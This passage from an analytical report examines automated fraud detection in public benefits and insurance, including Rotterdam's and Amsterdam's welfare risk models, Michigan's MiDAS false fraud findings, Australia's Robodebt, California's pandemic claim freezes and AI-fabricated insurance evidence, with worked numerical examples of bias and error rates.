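The number of recognised parents whom the state actually wronged is also uncertain. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that at least 20,000 had wrongly received compensation. The dispute concerns parents who lost their benefit for not answering letters, in cases where the benefits office could not show that it had sent any. Palmen called the report incorrect and incomplete. She argued that the mailing records show only that a standard letter went out, not whether or how the parent replied. Settling the dispute would require repeating the full assessments, which she refuses to do because it would leave parents uncertain again. The number of recognised victims is therefore a poor measure of how many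 honest people the tax authority accused, and an even poorer measure of how many the model flagged.

The state's liability may still grow. Van Arendonk (2026) reports in *Rechter oordeelt* on an interim judgment from November, in which a court in The Hague found that the state had acted unlawfully towards the children of one victim. The court held that the state could have foreseen that years of demands on their mother would harm the children.

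### Who scored high in Rotterdam

Rotterdam used a machine-learning model from 2017 to 2021 to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients by their risk of fraud. The city investigated an average of about 1,000 of the highest scorers a year. Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and its code through public records requests. It also obtained the training data, which the city had accidentally left in a file.

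The model used 315 inputs, including a person's age, gender, neighbourhood, languages and length of relationships, and caseworkers' comments on their appearance. It consisted of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions, such as whether the person was a woman. Each new tree was built to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and the model combined their outputs into a score between 0 and 1.

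The journalists tested the model by comparing the scores of real groups, such as parents and people without children. They also changed one fact about everybody in the data to see its effect by itself. Parents were about 1.7 times as common among the high scorers as in the data as a whole. But when the journalists changed the data so that everyone had one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from things that tend to go with parenthood, such as having been in a relationship.

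Language alone had a larger effect. People were about 2.2 times as likely to get a high score when the journalists set their Dutch to poor rather than good. Being young or having money problems also raised scores, and being a woman raised them slightly. These effects add up, so people were more than five times as likely to be flagged when given the characteristics of a migrant mother as when given those of a single Dutch man.

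The journalists did not get the results of the individual investigations, so they couldn't test whether the model was wrong more often about some groups than others. If young people did break the rules more often, an accurate model would also give them higher scores. But there is good reason to doubt this model's accuracy, because the city's own evaluation found it only 50% better than choosing people at random. Random checks found some breach of the rules in about 21% of cases, so about 32% of the people the model selected would have broken the rules, and the rest would have done nothing wrong. Those who had broken the rules included people who had made honest mistakes, because the training data did not distinguish mistakes from deliberate fraud.

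### How past suspicion became future suspicion

The model learned from 12,707 earlier investigations, according to a WIRED article republished by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. The city had chosen some people for investigation at random and others because of an anonymous tip, because they belonged to a group it was studying, such as young men in one neighbourhood, or because an earlier version of the model had picked them. About half of the people in the training data had broken a rule, compared with 21% in the random checks.

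This is the selective labels problem seen in Delhi. Besides hiding new kinds of fraud, it can falsely make one group look riskier than another. Suppose two groups of welfare recipients both break the rules 20% of the time. The city investigates 100 people from Group A at random and finds 20 breaches. It investigates 100 people from Group B because of tips, which are right half the time, and finds 50. A model trained on these results without accounting for how the city chose people will rate Group B as two and a half times as risky.

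The model now directs the city's next 100 investigations to Group B. It can't tell who in the group has broken a rule, so only 20 of the 100 people turn out to have done so. This partly corrects the error, because the city has now found 70 breaches in 200 Group B cases, or 35%. But if another 100 tips about Group B arrive every year, the group's apparent rate will never fall below 35%. Group A's will stay at 20%, and the model will keep sending every investigation to Group B even though the groups behave identically. The city could avoid this by training the model only on people chosen at random, or by adjusting for how it chose the others.

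It's not known which groups' data the tips in Rotterdam distorted, or by how much, but young people were clearly underrepresented. The training data included only 52 people under 27 when it should have had about 880, even though age affected the scores more than any other factor.

Rotterdam's programmers had written code to check whether the model singled out particular groups, but the city told Lighthouse Reports that nobody had used the code. The city stopped using the model in 2021, after outside auditors criticised it. It said its own later tests had also found bias that it couldn't remove, and it accepted the journalists' main findings.

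### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

In 2019, Amsterdam started designing Smart Check, a model meant to avoid these faults. It scored new applications, so it could catch mistakes before applicants spent money they would have to repay. Caseworkers already screened applications and passed suspicious ones to investigators. Smart Check was supposed to do this screening with fewer investigations and less bias. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

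Smart Check used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The designers left out age, gender, nationality and postcode, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how it reaches a score. They consulted outside experts and dropped some inputs after a council of welfare recipients and advocates objected. The council still opposed the project, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

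However, the training data again came from past investigations, about 3,400 of them, and the city admitted that staff had used their own judgement to decide which cases to investigate. The first model was also biased. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
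| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest that the model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests that it was unfair to Dutch ones. Both can be true because staff judged that 60% of the non-Dutch applications in these data deserved an investigation, compared with 47% of the Dutch ones. When groups differ like this, a model generally can't satisfy every measure of fairness at once.

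The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of wrongful investigations. This can still leave honest people unequally treated. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure to 13.7%, a non-Dutch applicant who needed no investigation would still have had a 34% chance of getting one, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant, because the same number of wrongful flags would fall on fewer blameless people. And if staff had been too quick to suspect non-Dutch applicants, the 60% was too high.

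To reduce the bias, the city gave some training cases more weight than others. Suppose 60 of 100 non-Western applicants in the data deserved an investigation, and 45 of 100 Western ones did. Counting each of the 60 as 0.875 of a case and each of the 45 as about 1.17 brings both groups to 52.5, and the remaining cases get the opposite adjustment. The model is then much less likely to link a characteristic to deserving an investigation merely because it is common among non-Western applicants.

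In tests on past applications, this nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between Western and non-Western nationalities. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and everyone else, a gap the city had not checked. The City of Amsterdam said in a public register that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost every sensitive characteristic, and that it could do better than staff at picking out applications worth investigating.

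### Smart Check in live use

Between June and August 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed, with the model now wrongly flagging women 22% more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

The model probably flagged too many applications because the city had set the cutoff at a score of 0.56. More than half of the training cases had deserved an investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. If 7% was the true rate, and the training cases were otherwise typical, an application that scored 0.56 had only about a 9% chance of deserving an investigation. The chance would have reached 56% only at a score of about 0.94. The city could have fixed this fairly easily.

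The reversed bias is harder to explain. Some of it may have been chance, since the pilot was small. Suppose 800 women and 800 men applied, and the model wrongly flagged 160 of the women and 131 of the men. A gap at least that large would arise about 6% of the time even if the model treated both sexes the same. The live applicants may also have differed from those in the earlier tests, or the reweighting may have overcorrected. The pilot may not have compared the model directly with caseworkers. Lighthouse Reports says the model replaced their screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person reviewed the same applications.

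The project's manager wanted another year of testing but could not say for certain that the model wasn't discriminating. In November 2023, the city official responsible for social affairs stopped the pilot, and later said that continuing with a biased algorithm would have been very hard to justify. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for a consultant.

Amsterdam then went back to screening by caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. The pilot is good evidence that fairness in tests may not carry over to live use, but it doesn't show that the caseworkers were fairer. The published error rates also depend on calculations the city ran itself, and it could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.

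### Finding errors and paying the right amount

A benefit system should pay each person what the rules entitle them to. All three systems had a narrower goal, and in the childcare case, pursuing it could move payments further from the right amount.

The family in the earlier example received €10,800 and should have received €10,530, so the error was €270. After the tax authority demanded everything back, the family was left with nothing from the benefit, and the error was €10,530, 39 times as large. But an office that measures success by money recovered would count the €10,800 as a success.

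Rotterdam's model predicted whether an investigator would find a breach of the rules, however small or accidental, so forgetting a form could count the same as hiding a job. The city said it wanted to keep people from receiving too little as well as too much, but the model's score did not measure how much anyone was owed.

Smart Check learned to predict which applications staff would consider worth investigating. This target is closer to correct payment, because an investigation could lead to corrected paperwork before any money went out. But a model that predicted staff judgements perfectly would also have reproduced their mistakes, and it could do nothing for people who never applied. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but not claiming it.

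The robot arm that flipped its Lego block had the same kind of faulty objective. In the childcare case, though, most of the pressure to pursue the wrong objective came from officials and politicians, who could have changed that objective at any time.

### Honest people who stop claiming

Honest people also respond to enforcement. They may report changes more carefully, avoid the office or stop claiming money they are owed.

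Suppose the childcare in the example is worth €5,000 a year to the parents, mostly because it lets them work more. With the benefit, they pay €1,200 and come out €3,800 ahead. If they later have to repay the benefit, the childcare costs them the full €12,000 and they lose €7,000. Parents who could absorb that loss should still claim if the chance of having to repay is below 35%. A family without savings, which might be refused a payment plan, could reasonably give up the benefit at a much lower risk, so the people who need the money most would be the most likely to withdraw.

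The Dutch evidence that this happened is thin. In 2021, a lawyer for a group of victims said that many of them were unwilling to file a complaint against the politicians involved because they feared it would be used against them. This account is second-hand, comes from one side's representative, and concerns filing complaints rather than claiming benefits.

Parents' choices when seeking compensation are a little more informative. Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026) reports that four in five choose SGH over the finance ministry's online portal, although SGH takes about three times as long to make an offer. Many may distrust the ministry, or they may prefer to tell their story to a person.

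Enforcement can also encourage honest people to report more. According to a government publication in Officiële bekendmakingen, benefit recipients reported more changes in their circumstances during a campaign to prevent large repayments. There was no comparison group, so the increase may have had other causes. It also doesn't rule out the possibility that some people stopped claiming altogether.

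A better test would compare how many eligible families claimed childcare benefit before and after the scandal became public, and check whether claims fell more among families with dual nationality. Without this comparison, an agency could easily believe it had reduced fraud when honest people had stopped claiming, because spending falls in both cases.

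## Automatic accusations and frozen payments in unemployment benefits

In the Dutch childcare affair, officials decided which parents to treat as fraudsters, but between October 2013 and August 2015 the US state of Michigan left many such decisions to a computer program. The program could label an unemployed person a fraudster, work out the penalty and start taking their tax refunds before anyone had read the file. In California in 2020, organised groups claimed benefits in other people's names, and the state paid out billions of dollars before it tightened its checks. It then suspended more than a million claims at once.

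US states run unemployment insurance under federal rules. Someone who loses a job claims a weekly benefit and reports any earnings for each week, because earnings can reduce the benefit. Employers also report wages, often as a quarterly total, so the two reports can appear to conflict even when both are accurate.

### How Michigan turned a mismatch into fraud

Michigan's program was the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2020), called it "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". MiDAS applied "logic trees", fixed chains of rules. The state's Unemployment Insurance Agency wrote the rules, and a contractor put them into software.

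One rule, known as income spreading, divided a person's wages for a quarter evenly over its weeks. Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a week for the first six weeks of a quarter, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other seven. She truthfully reports no earnings for those seven weeks. Her employer reports $6,000 for the quarter, which the rule spreads over 13 weeks at about $462 a week, so she appears to have hidden $462 in every week she claimed. The calculation is right only for people who earn the same amount every week, and few people who have just lost a job have earnings that steady.

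The agency found that Khadija Cole, one of the people who sued, had earned exactly $733.45 in each of 13 weeks. That looks like a quarterly total divided by 13, though a fixed salary would look the same. A consulting firm, CSG, had recommended spreading a quarter's income evenly across its weeks only when the employer had not replied and the claimant had given no credible earnings information. The complaint summarised in the same court's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (2018) alleges that MiDAS spread income this way even for people who had truthfully reported weeks without income.

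Other mismatches came from ordinary bookkeeping. Northern Express describes a part-time worker who was paid every two weeks. She reported half of each payment as her weekly income, but her employer reported what she had earned each week. MiDAS flagged her for the difference, although the agency averaged other people's wages in roughly the same way.

After flagging a mismatch, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used the post had 14. If no answer arrived, the rules required a finding that the person had deceived the agency on purpose. The program could not judge intent, and certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding even if the person indicated that they had not meant to give false information.

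The form did not warn people that failing to reply would count as fraud. CSG had advised the agency to make this clear and to have an examiner review each decision. It had also advised the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to make fraud findings because they thought them too harsh on claimants.

Many people never saw the questionnaires MiDAS sent them. According to the complaint, the program searched claims going back up to six years and sent the questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Some letters went to old addresses and were returned. If a person did not appeal within 30 days, the program demanded payment and then intercepted their tax refunds, and the agency could take part of their wages.

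The penalty was twice the overpayment if the overpayment was under $500, and four times the overpayment otherwise. For the 13 weeks, the agency billed Cole for $4,706 in benefits and $18,824 in penalties. The penalties, four-fifths of the bill, were for intentional fraud, but MiDAS couldn't assess intent. Cole later admitted fraud in a court-approved agreement during her bankruptcy, so her case illustrates how the bills grew, but not that she was innocent.

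According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency still took his tax refund. Three months later, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money.

### What the 93% error rate measures

The agency later reviewed its own findings. The first row below comes from *Contingent Fund, Penalty and Interest Account* (Gielczyk, 2019), a brief for the state legislature. The other rows come from the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

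| Fraud findings reviewed | Cases | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Made by computer, first review | over 22,000 | 93% |
| Made by computer, full review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Flagged by computer, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The full review covered cases that nobody had appealed, and it reversed about 70% of them overall. Among people who did appeal, judges upheld 8% of fraud findings, according to Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That may be lower than the roughly 30% left standing in the review partly because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

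In most of the cases behind the 93% error rate, the agency concluded that the person had been overpaid but had not intended to cheat. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's progress report, *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), found no overpayment at all in only about 5% of reversals. MiDAS was therefore much better at finding overpayments than at finding fraud. A claimant overpaid $1,000 by mistake should repay $1,000, but a fraud finding added a fourfold penalty, which raised the bill to $5,000.

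The table also doesn't show that adding an investigator halved the errors. Cases sent to investigators may have been stronger to begin with. Staff often applied the same logic trees, which could force them to find fraud when a questionnaire went unanswered. A 44% reversal rate is still very high for an accusation of deceit.

In August 2015, the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions after staff warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often. The following month, the U.S. Department of Labor told the director that an automated system was not allowed to make such decisions. The director disputed this, arguing that federal rules contained no such limit, according to a 2021 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan. An agency lawyer testified that his superiors had ignored his recommendation to change the fraud rules.

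### Penalties as a source of revenue

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency had strong financial reasons to look for fraud. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors had criticised it for missing overpayments and failing to collect penalties (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

Penalties and interest went into a special fund. Gielczyk reports that the fund's annual revenue rose from $13.1 million in 2009–10 to $61.0 million in 2015–16, and that its balance grew from $3.1 million in 2011 to $160.1 million in 2018. MiDAS can't account for all of this growth, because revenue had already doubled to $26.7 million in the last year before MiDAS launched, and the fund also receives penalties from employers. Nobody knows how much of the money came from people the agency wrongly accused.

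The agency also spent little of the money. In 2016–17 the legislature set aside $22.7 million of the fund for the agency's administration, but the agency used only $1.2 million. Far more went to job training, and $10 million went to the state's general budget. The state therefore gained from penalties, but these figures don't show that the agency received a bigger budget for finding more fraud. Still, penalizing an honest person raised the fund's revenue as much as penalizing a fraudster, at least until someone reversed the penalty.

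Illinois measured success partly by the staff time it saved. *Unemployment Insurance Integrity in Illinois* (NASCIO, 2015), the state's entry in a competition, presents automatically denying benefits to people who failed to respond as a way to stop staff wasting time on fraudulent claims. This assumes that people who don't respond are committing fraud, which the Michigan reviews give good reason to doubt.

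Even after the scandal, Republicans in the Michigan House suggested a more direct incentive, tying the agency's revenue to the penalties it recovered, according to 9&10 News (2024). They were responding to the agency's failure to recover most of its pandemic losses, but the proposal would have given the agency a financial reason to repeat its earlier mistake.

### Refunds and lawsuits

Under a federal court settlement, the agency suspended collection and reviewed its automatic findings. By August 2017, it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The legislature also banned fraud findings based solely on computer-identified mismatches.

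Refunds didn't cover losses such as a home or a car. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people could sue the state for damages when it violated their constitutional right to a fair process and no other adequate remedy existed. A $20 million settlement followed, which a court approved in January 2024. It covers about 3,000 people, an average of roughly $6,700 each before any legal fees, whereas Carr puts the number wrongly accused at about 40,000.

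A separate federal case against two agency supervisors, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, failed in 2023. The appeals court found that the state had not cut off benefits that any of the four remaining plaintiffs were still receiving, and that they had some notice and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. It ruled that the supervisors had not violated any clearly established law, without deciding whether the notices were constitutional.

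### Averaged incomes in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, made a similar mistake over longer periods. It used a simple rule, not AI, to spread income from tax records over the time people received benefits. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing while claiming benefits in the second. Averaging gives A$1,000 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the person seems to have hidden A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits.

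The judge who approved the first settlement said it should have been "obvious" that many recipients had no steady income, but he was not convinced that the government had known from the start that the scheme was unlawful, according to The New Daily's *‘Shameful chapter’: Court approves $1.2b Robodebt settlement* (2021). A royal commission, a formal public inquiry, delivered a scathing report on the scheme and its architects in July 2023. The Conversation reports that the commission's findings led to an appeal against the first settlement, in which the government had agreed to repay A$751 million in unlawful debts plus A$112 million in interest.

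On 23 June 2026, a court approved a second settlement, which provides another A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments should go out between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who want an individual assessment will wait until at least mid-2028. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports that about 125,000 people registered, which works out to an average of about A$3,800 each. Compensation also depends on answering an official notice in time, because eligible people who missed the registration deadline get nothing from this settlement.

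### False claims at scale in California

California's unemployment rate rose from 4.3% in February 2020 to 16.2% in April. Its Employment Development Department (EDD) regularly processed more than 400,000 new claims a week that spring and summer, according to the state's Legislative Analyst's Office (2021). A new federal programme also covered self-employed people, who had no former employer to dispute a false claim and could at first certify their own eligibility.

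The California State Auditor (2021) found that the department had also removed a key safeguard against improper payments without fully understanding what the safeguard did, and paid about $1 billion while it was off. A federal inspector general warned the department about fraud in May 2020, but the Los Angeles Times' *California failed to heed warnings of unemployment benefit fraud for months* (2021) reports that the department took about four months to automate an important check.

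A group with a list of stolen identities could file the same kind of claim many times. The California State Auditor found more than 1,700 claims from a single address. The department also paid about $810 million on 45,000 claims linked to prisoners, or about $18,000 per claim. The auditor notes that thirty-five states already compared claims with prison records, and that California had considered doing so in 2016. These cases show how quickly organised groups could exploit missing checks, but they are weak evidence that claimants adapt to detectors, because often no detector was in place.

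Estimates of the total loss rose over time. In January 2021, the auditor reported more than $10 billion in possibly fraudulent payments. The state later put its losses at $20 billion or more, about 11% of the $178 billion it had paid in benefits, according to KTVU's *California’s unemployment fraud reaches at least $20 billion*. Both figures are rough, and a later audit found that the department could no longer reliably estimate its improper payments, according to Courthouse News.

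Michigan also went from falsely accusing claimants of fraud to paying ineligible ones. Bridge Michigan reports that the agency removed fraud controls from MiDAS during the pandemic, and an audit estimated that $10.2 billion went to people who were ineligible or possibly ineligible.

### More than a million claims on hold

Around New Year's Eve 2020, California suspended payment on 1.4 million unemployment claims. The state's unemployment agency had found about 3.5 million potentially fraudulent claims and had already disqualified nearly 2 million of them, according to Insurance Journal (2021). It told 1.1 million people to prove their identity, mostly through an outside company's website. Pacific Coast Business Times' *State says it’s still getting a handle on unemployment fraud* gives the results in mid-February 2021.

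| What had happened by mid-February | People or claims |
|---|---|
| Verified their identity | 409,000 |
| Never opened the email | 454,000 |
| Gave up or could not verify their identity | 71,000 |
| Started but did not finish | 10,000 |
| Known or suspected fraud | 67,000 |

The 454,000 unopened emails did not necessarily belong to fraudsters. The Legislative Analyst's Office (2022) later reported that more than 600,000 of the 1.1 million claims had proved legitimate, so at least 190,000 people with valid claims had not finished verifying by mid-February, about six weeks after their payments stopped. Michigan's rule would have declared someone a fraudster after at most two weeks without a response.

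More than half of these 1.1 million claims were therefore false positives. Some of the rest may also have been legitimate, since honest people may have been unable to verify their identity. Fraud was common in California at the time, so a low base rate can't fully explain the false positives. The hold was also very broad, and the department gave claimants no warning. Legitimate claimants missed weeks of payments when many had no other income.

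The California State Auditor also counted 344,000 frozen bank accounts and found that the department had no plan for unfreezing the legitimate ones. The department's call centre couldn't make up for the lack of a plan. A companion audit found that the department had known for years that the centre performed badly.

The legislature also had trouble finding out how many claims the department refused. The department reported 705,000 disqualifications, but according to the Legislative Analyst's Office, it disqualified 3.4 million claims under a single section of the law in the same period.

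### Did the fraud move elsewhere?

A group blocked in one state could try another state or programme, but there is little direct evidence of how often this happened. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA wins U.S. Department of Labor award for smashing unemployment fraud ring* (2023) describes a group that took more than $250,000 in several states. This shows that one group could operate across state lines, but not that tighter checks pushed it from one state to the next.

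The evidence of movement within a programme is somewhat better. In *The AI Threat to Fraud Detection*, Miller reports that fraud investigators described networks that switched to call centres after their online applications failed, and changed their approach whenever a check blocked them. These interviews support the claim that fraudsters adapt, but do not show how many do.

California's weekly claims were regularly above 400,000 in the spring and summer of 2020 but had settled at about 200,000 by October, around the time the department introduced important new checks. The drop may mean that fraudsters gave up or went elsewhere, or that fewer people were losing their jobs. If states introduced similar checks at different times, researchers could look for a rise in suspicious claims in the states that did not yet have them. A comparable test in the Delhi tax study found little sign that clients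 of suspected firms had replaced their lost credits.

### One identity against many

Suppose an identity check stops 95% of false claims and wrongly stops 5% of honest ones. A group that files 50 claims, each under a different stolen identity, has a 92% chance of getting at least one through if the results are independent. If each attempt costs $20, each success costs $400 on average. The prison-linked claims in California paid about $18,000 each. Stopping 97.5% of false claims would double the cost of a success to $800, which would discourage few people.

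An honest claimant among the unlucky 5% can't file again as a different person and has to prove who they are, perhaps by calling a number that nobody answers. As in the British case, the group also learns faster than an honest claimant, because it sees 50 results instead of one.

Most of the strategic classification models described earlier don't capture this difference, because they give each person one set of features and one move. A detector can do well in such a model and still keep facing new attempts in practice.

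The group's advantage shrinks if the office can tell that claims are connected. In the example, a check that recognised a shared address might stop all 50 claims, so the chance of at least one success would be much lower than 92%. Such a check burdens honest people less than asking everyone for more documents. It can still flag honest people, since residents of a homeless shelter also share an address. A link between claims is therefore a better reason to ask questions than to refuse payment.

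### AI screening and the next round of adaptation

Federal agencies now report large savings from automated screening. Miller cites a Treasury announcement that machine learning helped stop or recover more than $4 billion in fraudulent and other improper payments in the 2024 fiscal year, up from $652 million the year before. The word "helped" leaves the models' contribution unclear, and improper payments include honest mistakes. Like Michigan's penalty revenue, the total also doesn't measure how many legitimate payments the screening delayed.

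Miller expects fraudsters to adapt faster than agencies. An agency may need years to buy a system, and changes to a model can require privacy and fairness reviews. A criminal network can change its claims within a day and could use AI to test many variations. Miller doesn't measure how much AI speeds this up, but the general concern is well founded. In the GAO's 2026 report on Medicare, contractors also described fraudsters switching to new services once investigators noticed the fraud.

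Miller recommends that agencies try to fool their own models before using them, and that contracts require suppliers to keep the models updated. Both precautions seem sensible. Miller also proposes that refusal letters reveal less about what triggered a flag, which is harder to reconcile with what happened in Michigan. Fraudsters can learn from a detailed refusal, but Michigan's questionnaires left out the grounds for suspicion, which made it hard for people to correct mistakes.

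An agency can limit this conflict by explaining the facts of a case without explaining the model. Michigan's agency could have written to a claimant that an employer had reported $6,000 for the quarter and that the agency had spread it over 13 weeks. An honest claimant could then have replied with a few payslips, while a fraudster would have learned only that the agency compares claims with wage records, which is already well known. The conflict is harder to avoid when a machine-learning model flags a claim for an unusual combination of details, since there may be no single fact for the claimant to correct.

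## Insurance claims with AI-made evidence

California used identity checks to verify who was filing a claim. A private insurer usually knows its customer, but it has to decide whether the flood or accident really happened. It often relies on photographs, invoices and medical records sent in by the claimant, and AI has made all three much easier to fabricate.

Forged evidence is not new, but Matt Gilham, an anti-fraud consultant, told Insurance Times that fraudsters can now find, create or alter it more quickly and easily. Easier manipulation also affects honest claimants, because their genuine photographs are now weaker evidence.

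### Why a photograph proves less than it did

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 claims for some kind of damage are false, and 95% of honest claimants can send a convincing photograph. If only 5% of people with false claims can do the same, the insurer receives photographs with 855 honest claims and 5 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the claims with photographs are false. If cheap tools raise the 5% to 80%, 80 false claims arrive with photographs, and 8.6% of the claims with photographs are false, which is close to the 10% the insurer would have estimated without seeing any.

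Cheap fabrication also changes which frauds are worth attempting. Someone who cares only about money will make a false claim if

(1 − *d*)*V* − *dL* > *c*

where *V* is the payout, *d* the chance of detection, *L* the loss from getting caught and *c* the cost of fabricating the evidence. Take a payout of £500, a 10% chance of detection and a loss of £2,000. The left side comes to £250, so the fraud isn't worth attempting if the evidence costs £300, but it is if the evidence costs £5. With a payout of £20,000 the left side is £17,800, and a cost of £300 would never have put anyone off. Cheaper fabrication should therefore matter most for small claims.

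The law firm Browne Jacobson cites a survey in which 93% of claims handlers thought fraudsters were targeting smaller claims. Insurers check these claims least thoroughly. Jon Bethell of the broker Verlingue told Insurance Times that it isn't economic to send an inspector to every £2,000 claim.

### Detected fraud, 2023 to 2026

British insurers publish more figures than most. The table combines totals from the Association of British Insurers (ABI), the industry's trade body, with figures from two large insurers, Aviva and Zurich. The ABI's newer results come from Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*, Aviva's figures from its own publication (Aviva, 2026), and Zurich's from *Zurich detects record £109.3m of fraudulent claims* (Simms, 2026). The averages are the value divided by the number of claims.

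| Insurers | Period | Claims detected | Value | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK industry | 2023 | 88,100 | £1.14 billion | £12,900 |
| UK industry | 2024 | 98,400 | £1.16 billion | £11,800 |
| UK industry | 2025 | 93,900 | £1.34 billion | £14,300 |
| Aviva, with Direct Line | 2025 | 18,400 | £233 million | £12,700 |
| Zurich | 12 months to autumn 2026 | 4,359 | £109.3 million | £25,100 |

The ABI revises its totals, so the rows aren't perfectly comparable. It now puts the 2024 total at £1.18 billion and says cases fell 2.7% in 2025, while the published counts in the table imply a fall of 4.6%.

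None of these figures measures the total amount of fraud. The number of detected cases is the number of false claims multiplied by the share that insurers catch. If false claims had risen by 10% in 2025 and the share caught had fallen by 11.5%, the number detected would still have dropped by 2.7%. The City of London Police officer in charge of insurance fraud called the detected cases "likely to be just the tip of the iceberg", which is plausible but not an estimate.

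Better detection can also produce a record, since an insurer that improves it should expect to find more fraud even if its customers have not changed. Allianz UK found £92.6 million of fraud in the first half of 2025, up 34% on a year earlier, according to *Allianz turns to AI to tackle huge spike in insurance fraud* (Garlick, 2025). Aviva's total also rose because 2025 was the first year it counted the Direct Line brands, which it bought that July. Fraud figures for the rest of its British business still rose, with the value of detected motor fraud up 39%. Aviva describes the 18,400 claims as "suspect", so the total includes claims that no court has judged.

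The industry figures give only mixed support to the idea that easier fabrication has led to many more small false claims. Overall, insurers detected fewer cases and the average value rose. Travel insurance fits the idea better. Detected cases there rose by 85% to 4,500 while their total value rose by only 16%, so the average fell by more than a third, to about £1,900. But insurers might just have started checking small travel claims more closely. And if most small frauds go undetected, their number could rise sharply with little effect on the figures for detected fraud.

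### How much of it involves AI

Neither the ABI's totals nor Aviva's include a count of claims with AI-made evidence. Aviva reports only a "growing number" of claims with AI-generated images and manipulated documents, particularly in motor insurance, where fraudsters fabricate accident scenes and damage. Gilham told Insurance Times that nobody consistently measures how common fraudulent evidence is, particularly fraudulent documents.

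An AI-written summary in OECD's *AI-Generated Evidence Fuels Record Insurance Fraud at Aviva* (2026) attributes all of the roughly £230 million in fraud to fake scenes and documents made with AI. Aviva's statement doesn't support this, since it describes many kinds of fraud that need no AI, such as exaggerated injuries, inflated repair bills and car hire charges.

The survey that Browne Jacobson cites also found that 94% of claims handlers suspect AI manipulation in at least 5% of claims. This shows how widespread the suspicion is, but not that 5% of claims are manipulated. Handlers who can't recognise a good fake can't reliably estimate how many they have seen.

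The insurers and trade body that published the totals in the table weren't trying to sell detection software, although Aviva does use its statement to promote its investment in analytics. Some of the more alarming descriptions come from people with services to sell. Durkin, who describes fabricated identities and evidence in *How AI is changing insurance fraud and the ways investigators catch it* (2026), directs investigations at a claims firm. France and Budworth, who argue in *How AI is making insurance fraud harder to detect* (2026) that AI has made organised fraud faster and cheaper, work for a law firm with insurance clients. All three see the cases and may well be right, but their descriptions don't show how many cases there are.

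Court cases so far offer limited insight into AI-made evidence. Aviva describes a deliberate collision followed by inflated claims for injuries and car hire worth £470,000. Video evidence showed that none of the witnesses who appeared in court had been at the scene. The case collapsed, and two sisters were convicted of conspiracy to defraud. The ABI describes a man who used several identities to make false home insurance claims, collected nearly £12,000 and received a 20-month sentence. Neither account mentions AI, but both show that people could get past ordinary checks without it, at least for a while.

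Aviva says that motor fraudsters are moving from staged collisions to exaggerated claims. Across the industry, however, contrived incidents or losses grew faster in 2025 than any other type of fraud, rising 30% to about 5,600 cases. Exaggeration remained far more common, at 26,900 cases. Both accounts may be true, because the industry category also covers losses outside motor insurance, and Aviva may have different customers from other insurers. A fabricated photograph could support either an invented claim or an exaggerated one, so the split between the two is weak evidence about the use of AI.

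### Can people or software spot the fakes?

The US National Insurance Crime Bureau, an industry body, recommends training investigators to recognise signs of manipulation. Such training may help little with photographs. In *The impact of AI-generated claims and auto insurance fraud*, a report from the actuarial consultancy Milliman, Gaweda, van Es and colleagues (2025) write that even highly trained experts struggle to identify images manipulated with AI.

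Engineers train an image detector on real photographs and on pictures from existing image generators, and it learns the traces that distinguish the two. A new generator may leave different traces, so an insurer can't determine the detector's error rate on the new generator's pictures by testing it on older ones. The insurer would need to test the detector on new pictures after each major generator release, ideally with someone other than the seller running the test.

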